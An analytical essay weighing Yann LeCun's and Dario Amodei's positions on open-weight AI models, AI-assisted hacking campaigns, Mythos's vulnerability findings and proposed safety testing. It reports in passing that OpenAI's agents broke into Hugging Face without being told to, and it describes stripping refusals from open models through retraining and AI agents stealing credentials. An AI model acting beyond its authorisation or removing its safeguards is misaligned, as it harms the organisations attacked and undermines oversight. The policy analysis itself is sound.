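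The attack still matters to the argument about open models because Anthropic caught it. The company's monitoring flagged the activity, and over ten days its staff banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. Graham told Congress that Anthropic could do this because the hackers "had to use our systems". If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer could not have seen them or cut them off. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Amodei makes this point about open weights generally.

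LeCun's side can cite the same facts. Anthropic had full control of Claude and still took up to two weeks to notice the attack, and a handful of break-ins succeeded. Banning an account also does not stop a well-funded group from getting AI elsewhere. Josh Brecheen, the Republican who chairs one of the two subcommittees, said at the hearing that such attackers "will find other ways to access this technology".

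Comparing known incidents will not settle whether open or closed models are safer. Anthropic could report this attack because it had the logs. Nobody keeps equivalent logs when a hacker runs an open-weight model privately, so a shortage of reports of attacks using open models would not show that hackers avoid them.

### LeCun's verdict on Mythos

The same dispute resumed on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to a group of technology companies, so that they could find and fix flaws in critical software. Two days later LeCun wrote on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX (2026). He was now accusing Anthropic of fooling itself, whereas in November he had accused people of deliberately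 scaring the public.

LeCun was replying to a post from Aisle, a security firm that competes with Anthropic through its own AI system for finding software flaws. Stanislav Fort, its chief scientist, describes the test behind the post in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words), spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

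Fort gave the models the relevant section of code, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. He acknowledges this, and also that some prompts included hints and that he did not let the models run code or use tools. After a reader's challenge, he also tested the FreeBSD code with the flaw repaired. He ran six models three times each. Three reported a flaw in the repaired code every time, and only one was right every time.

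Fort wrote that Mythos is "almost certainly" capable "to an outstanding degree", but that Anthropic had exaggerated how exclusive its abilities were. In a later discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, he complained that people were confusing his "toy experiments" with Aisle's real record of finding flaws. He thinks that record matches that of Mythos and sometimes surpasses it. By April, Aisle counted more than 180 flaws that it had found using a range of models and that outsiders had confirmed.

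If Fort is right, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos protects less than it seems to, because people can do much of the same work with other models. That would support LeCun's view that keeping models closed achieves little. But it would also mean that many inexpensive models already have useful hacking skills, which makes the danger Anthropic described in 2025 more believable.

Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found "thousands" of severe flaws rested on only 198 manually reviewed cases, many of them in older software or impractical to exploit, according to a Tom's Hardware analysis summarised in *Anthropic’s claims for Claude Mythos raise questions*.

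The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the best independent test. According to profserious in *The 'Mythos Moment'*, the institute had Mythos attack a simulated corporate network, a job that would take a skilled professional about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Unlike Aisle's models, it had to link many steps together by itself. A simulation is easier to attack than a company whose staff are fighting back, but the result is still very hard to reconcile with the "BS" label.

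### Did the forecast come true?

Anthropic predicted in November 2025 that many more attackers would use the same techniques, including groups with less skill and money. Its cryptography research the following July is evidence of what AI can do rather than how criminals are using it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and proposed as an American standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, although nobody had yet deployed it. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com, which is strong outside confirmation of the result. Beaumont was right that the 2025 hackers invented nothing, but by mid-2026 AI was helping to find new attacks.

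The most direct evidence about attackers is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out on 10 September, as Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported. Anthropic says that the way of working it described in 2025 has "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". It gives these examples, among others:

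- An espionage group with apparent links to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.
- A group in China that included two undergraduates used Claude to look for unknown flaws in network equipment, and turned up more than a dozen possible ones in a month.
- Criminals who broke into a software supplier took over 2,100 access tokens, which work like temporary passwords, from more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.
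- A lone activist stole about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

People still chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the cases, as its critics had wanted. It found no hacking with Mythos or its other most powerful models, so the attackers had done all this with weaker ones. The activist spent a month using only access stolen from paying customers, which again shows how much a closed model's monitoring can miss.

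These are Anthropic's own cases, and it says it chose the most notable ones, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) retells them without checking them independently. There is some outside support, including a report Microsoft had published in July on the theft method the Russian-linked group used, but it backs up Anthropic's description of the hacking more than its account of the AI's role. At the December hearing, Google's Royal Hansen had testified that his company's investigators were finding malware in active use that had LLMs write or disguise its code. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also showed that AI can attack a real company without anyone telling it to.

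The forecast has held up well, and LeCun's dismissal of the threat looks much weaker than it did in November 2025, even if one discounts Anthropic's evidence as self-interested. None of the later evidence concerns the campaign in the original report. It does make it more plausible that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in that campaign, but Anthropic has still not published the data or method behind the figure.

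## Are Amodei's warnings meant to get open models banned?

Amodei has never called for a ban on open-weight models as such. But he wants the government to test powerful models and block dangerous ones, and the most capable open-weight models would probably fail those tests. LeCun is therefore right about part of the effect, but he has much weaker evidence that Amodei's purpose is to shut out competitors.

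### How the alleged scheme works

Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture argue that when an AI company warns of disaster, alarmed politicians write rules that hurt its open competitors. These rules would require expensive tests, or safeguards that work only while the developer controls the model. A rich closed developer could comply, but a start-up may not be able to afford the tests, and nobody who gives away a model's weights can promise to monitor its users or take it back. Open models would then drop out of the market, and their users would become paying customers of the closed companies.

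LeCun made this accusation most fully in an X post on 22 November 2026, replying to someone who had shared video of Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. Faisal reports that he called Amodei's position "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic to keep control of "the dogma". In June he had said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

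David Sacks argues, according to Axios, that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. That could happen whatever the rules' supporters intend, but Sacks has also accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Nvidia also alleges regulatory capture, and it has a financial interest in the dispute because it sells chips to people who run open models and Amodei wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China.

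LeCun's printing-press comparison works only if an LLM is like a book. He says LLMs spread knowledge rather than generate it, and if so, restricting them would resemble censorship. But unlike a book, an AI agent can also break into a computer. In a June 2026 speech at the United Nations, LeCun conceded that LLMs can invent new things "a little bit" in coding and mathematics. Hacking largely involves code, so his exception covers the danger with the most evidence behind it.

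### LeCun's case for open models

LeCun's UN speech, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, also contains his best positive argument for open models. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. If a handful of American and Chinese companies supply those assistants, their biases will shape what everyone reads. LeCun thinks no AI system can be unbiased, so people need many assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers. Most countries cannot build a leading model, but they could adapt an open one to their own languages and values.

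LeCun's Project Tapestry is meant to supply that model. Participants train it on their own data, using their own computers, and exchange only the model's parameters, so no country has to hand over its archives. Researchers also need open weights, which they can study and modify more freely than closed models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

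A regulator could reply that preserving Vietnamese or Kazakh doesn't require a model that can design a virus, so open models could stay below the dangerous level. LeCun answers that "people will just use the best system that's around". If open models had to stay far behind, users would leave them for closed ones, and the diversity would be lost anyway. The size of the gap that would drive users away depends on the task. Someone who wants a letter translated may not notice a gap that matters a great deal to a programmer.

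### What Amodei asked for in 2019 and 2023

LeCun says the scheme began with GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only a much smaller version, fearing that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Amodei and six co-authors called the decision an experiment and said they were not sure it was right. They suggested that governments monitor AI's effects and measure its progress, but did not ask for restrictions on what anyone could publish.

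OpenAI released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that this gave the company time to study the risks and benefits between releases. OpenAI published the full model that November, so the supposed start of a campaign against open models ended with the model's open release.

LeCun has a better point about the hype. According to 观察者网, *New Scientist* called the fears overblown the day after the announcement. Cornell researchers later rated the credibility of text from the model's full version at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August, so holding back the full version probably prevented very little.

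By 2023 Amodei was asking for much more. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) proposed tighter security for chips and models, more money for the science of testing, and a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. He also listed "uncontrolled release" alongside theft as a way for a trained model to get out.

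At the hearing, Amodei said small and medium-sized open models were not seriously dangerous, and the risks of those already released were "relatively limited". But he called scaling them up "a very dangerous path", according to Tech Policy Press's transcript, because developers can no longer change a model or cut off anyone's access once they have released it. He wanted senators to challenge advocates of open release to solve that problem.

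An earlier exchange at the hearing supports LeCun's claim more strongly. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about "safety brakes", and Amodei agreed that besides testing models before release, "we also need a mechanism for recalling things" in case the tests were wrong. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a recall requirement, taken literally, would have ruled out open release for every model the law covered, though Amodei did not say so.

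In 2025, Amodei asked for less, supporting laws that would require companies to disclose their safety procedures. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic had backed such laws because nobody yet knew enough to write good binding rules. Some people thought this was far too timid. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called his gradual approach "dangerously naive" for someone who expected powerful AI within a year or two. Disclosure laws are an unlikely way to get open models banned, so LeCun's "always" does not fit the record.

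### The denial of July 2026

In his July 2025 podcast interview, Amodei called open source "a red herring" when discussing competition. He said that customers care whether a model is good and that somebody still has to pay to run it even if the weights are free.

That was harder to believe a year later. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, approached the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, and the Trump administration considered acting against such models. On 24 July, Huang posted on X for the first time, sharing an open letter that defended them. The letter had 25 corporate signatories at that point, according to Fortune (2026), and 235 by early August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

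Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models increase competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and let outsiders find flaws. It concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Google and OpenAI signed it late, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline. Signing does not prove much about a company's views, though, since OpenAI has also warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

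Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect companies like his from competition without stopping attackers. He proposed three other measures:

- The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
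- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, at much lower cost than starting from scratch.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to go through safety testing before release.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that attackers could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years. The signatories have a better case in computer security, where the same model can find a flaw and help repair it. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the defenders were using commercial models that restricted the skills they needed. OpenAI had loosened those restrictions for its own agents.

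### Could an open model pass the test?

Suppose a company trains a model that, without safeguards, could help a biology graduate make a dangerous virus. By law, the company must show before release that people will not be able to get that help.

If the company keeps the model closed, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run a second program that scans conversations for them. If evaluators send 1,000 such requests and get two useful answers, the company can fix those two weaknesses and pass the evaluation. If someone finds a new way around the safeguards a month later, the company can block it for every user.

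Now suppose the company wants to publish the same weights. Anyone could retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without the second program, so the evaluators have to test what users could turn it into. After cheap retraining, the model answers 950 of the 1,000 requests, and the company fails the evaluation. The company also could not have repaired the model after release.

The law applies the same rules to open and closed models, but it effectively bans open release for models above a certain level of ability. Amodei's denial is still literally true, because he denies only that he is seeking a ban on open models "as a category". He says testing should determine whether they are riskier. But many would fail for reasons he gives himself, because guardrails are hard to apply to open models and nobody can withdraw the models once they are released.

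This does not make the test unfair, because the open version in the example is more dangerous. LeCun can object to the result only by arguing that such dangers are exaggerated, as he does, or that openness is worth the extra risk.

Some open models might also pass. A developer could try to leave the dangerous knowledge out, although someone might later train it back in. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open models safer. Regulators could consider how much danger a release adds beyond what people can already download, or allow it after a delay, similar to OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2.

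The question already matters in practice. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, and that many of the companies doing it publish their weights. Suppose regulators had set the limit for releases at the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. If open developers were six months behind, the rule would have started to block their releases by October.

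China is a bigger problem for Amodei's plan. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and an American law cannot stop them from publishing weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate to prevent AI-made biological weapons. If China refused, the US would have to leave the leading open models untested or bar Americans from using those that failed. The second option comes close to the ban on Chinese models that Amodei says would achieve nothing.

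### Who would pay

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Start-ups and universities would be exempt. LeCun's AMI Labs would probably be exempt for now too, but Meta would not. It is unclear how the rule would treat a consortium like Tapestry.

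Anthropic would have to hire an independent evaluator, publish regular risk reports and protect its systems against theft. It could face fines tied to its worldwide revenue, and the government could block its releases. Amodei went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing evaluators inside the leading labs, government power to stop risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Sacks called that plan regulatory capture as well, but the wait would affect the leading labs first. If open developers are only a few months behind, a 90-day delay could help them catch up.

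The critics are right that a large company can absorb such costs more easily. Mishcon de Reya thinks exempting smaller developers is the right structure, but that AI labs should not set the thresholds alone. A threshold that looks generous in 2026 could cover many more developers in a few years if nobody raises it.

### When Washington restricted Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos. The White House had flagged a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The export controls took the models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

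Some technologists said Anthropic had brought this on itself. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) included a *Financial Times* count of the words Anthropic and Amodei had published that year. Five in every 1,000 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 in every 1,000 for OpenAI and Altman.

LeCun condemned the order too, saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). This is good evidence that he objects to the controls themselves, not just to Anthropic. The order also illustrated his warning about single points of control, since customers who had downloaded an open model would have kept it.

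The episode is more awkward for Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block dangerous models but whose company objected when officials judged its own models a risk. The two positions are compatible, because he asks for independent assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions. Still, a company that had captured its regulator would not expect this treatment. The Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic in February, in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. These events don't prove that Amodei is sincere, since schemes can backfire, but they show that his warnings can hurt his own company.

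### From interest to motive

Anthropic has an interest in weaker open competition. It went public in November 2026 in an $81 billion offering, Faisal reports, and each business that adopts an open model is one less paying customer. But LeCun has interests too. AMI Labs favours open source, and Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which sell hardware for running models, take part in Tapestry. These interests alone don't prove a commercial motive for either Amodei's warnings or LeCun's defence of open models.

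Both men held their views before they had these companies. LeCun argued strongly inside Meta for the open release of Llama 2. Amodei publicly supported the decision to withhold GPT-2 when OpenAI was a non-profit with no product to protect. The GPT-2 decision, which LeCun treats as the start of a scheme, is therefore some of the better evidence that Amodei's worry is sincere.

Amodei could, up to a point, be both deluded and scheming. He could sincerely overestimate the danger, exaggerate it further to win support for a rule, and be pleased that the rule also helps Anthropic.

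The economist Bruce Yandle described this mixture of sincere belief and self-interest in 1983 in "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited because the laws closed the legal shops. Whether the laws were wise did not depend on either group's motives. Yandle's story has two separate groups, but a single company or person can have both motives.

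Amodei's proposals partly match what a company that cared only about profit would want. Such a company would want the crackdown on distillation, which protects Anthropic's product directly and makes the world safer only indirectly. Critics also find it an awkward demand from a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Chip controls would hold back Chinese rivals too, although Amodei's main reason for them is his fear of an authoritarian military with superior AI, which applies equally to unreleased models. But a company that cared only about profit would not exempt small competitors or invite the government to block its own products, and it would not have opposed a ban on Chinese open models just when Washington was considering one.

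Amodei's motives are hardest to infer from the testing proposal, because someone sincerely worried about AI's dangers and someone seeking a monopoly could both support it. They would disagree about whether to release a powerful open model if someone built one whose safeguards survived retraining. To be consistent with his stated reasons, Amodei would have to support its release, even if it took customers from Claude.
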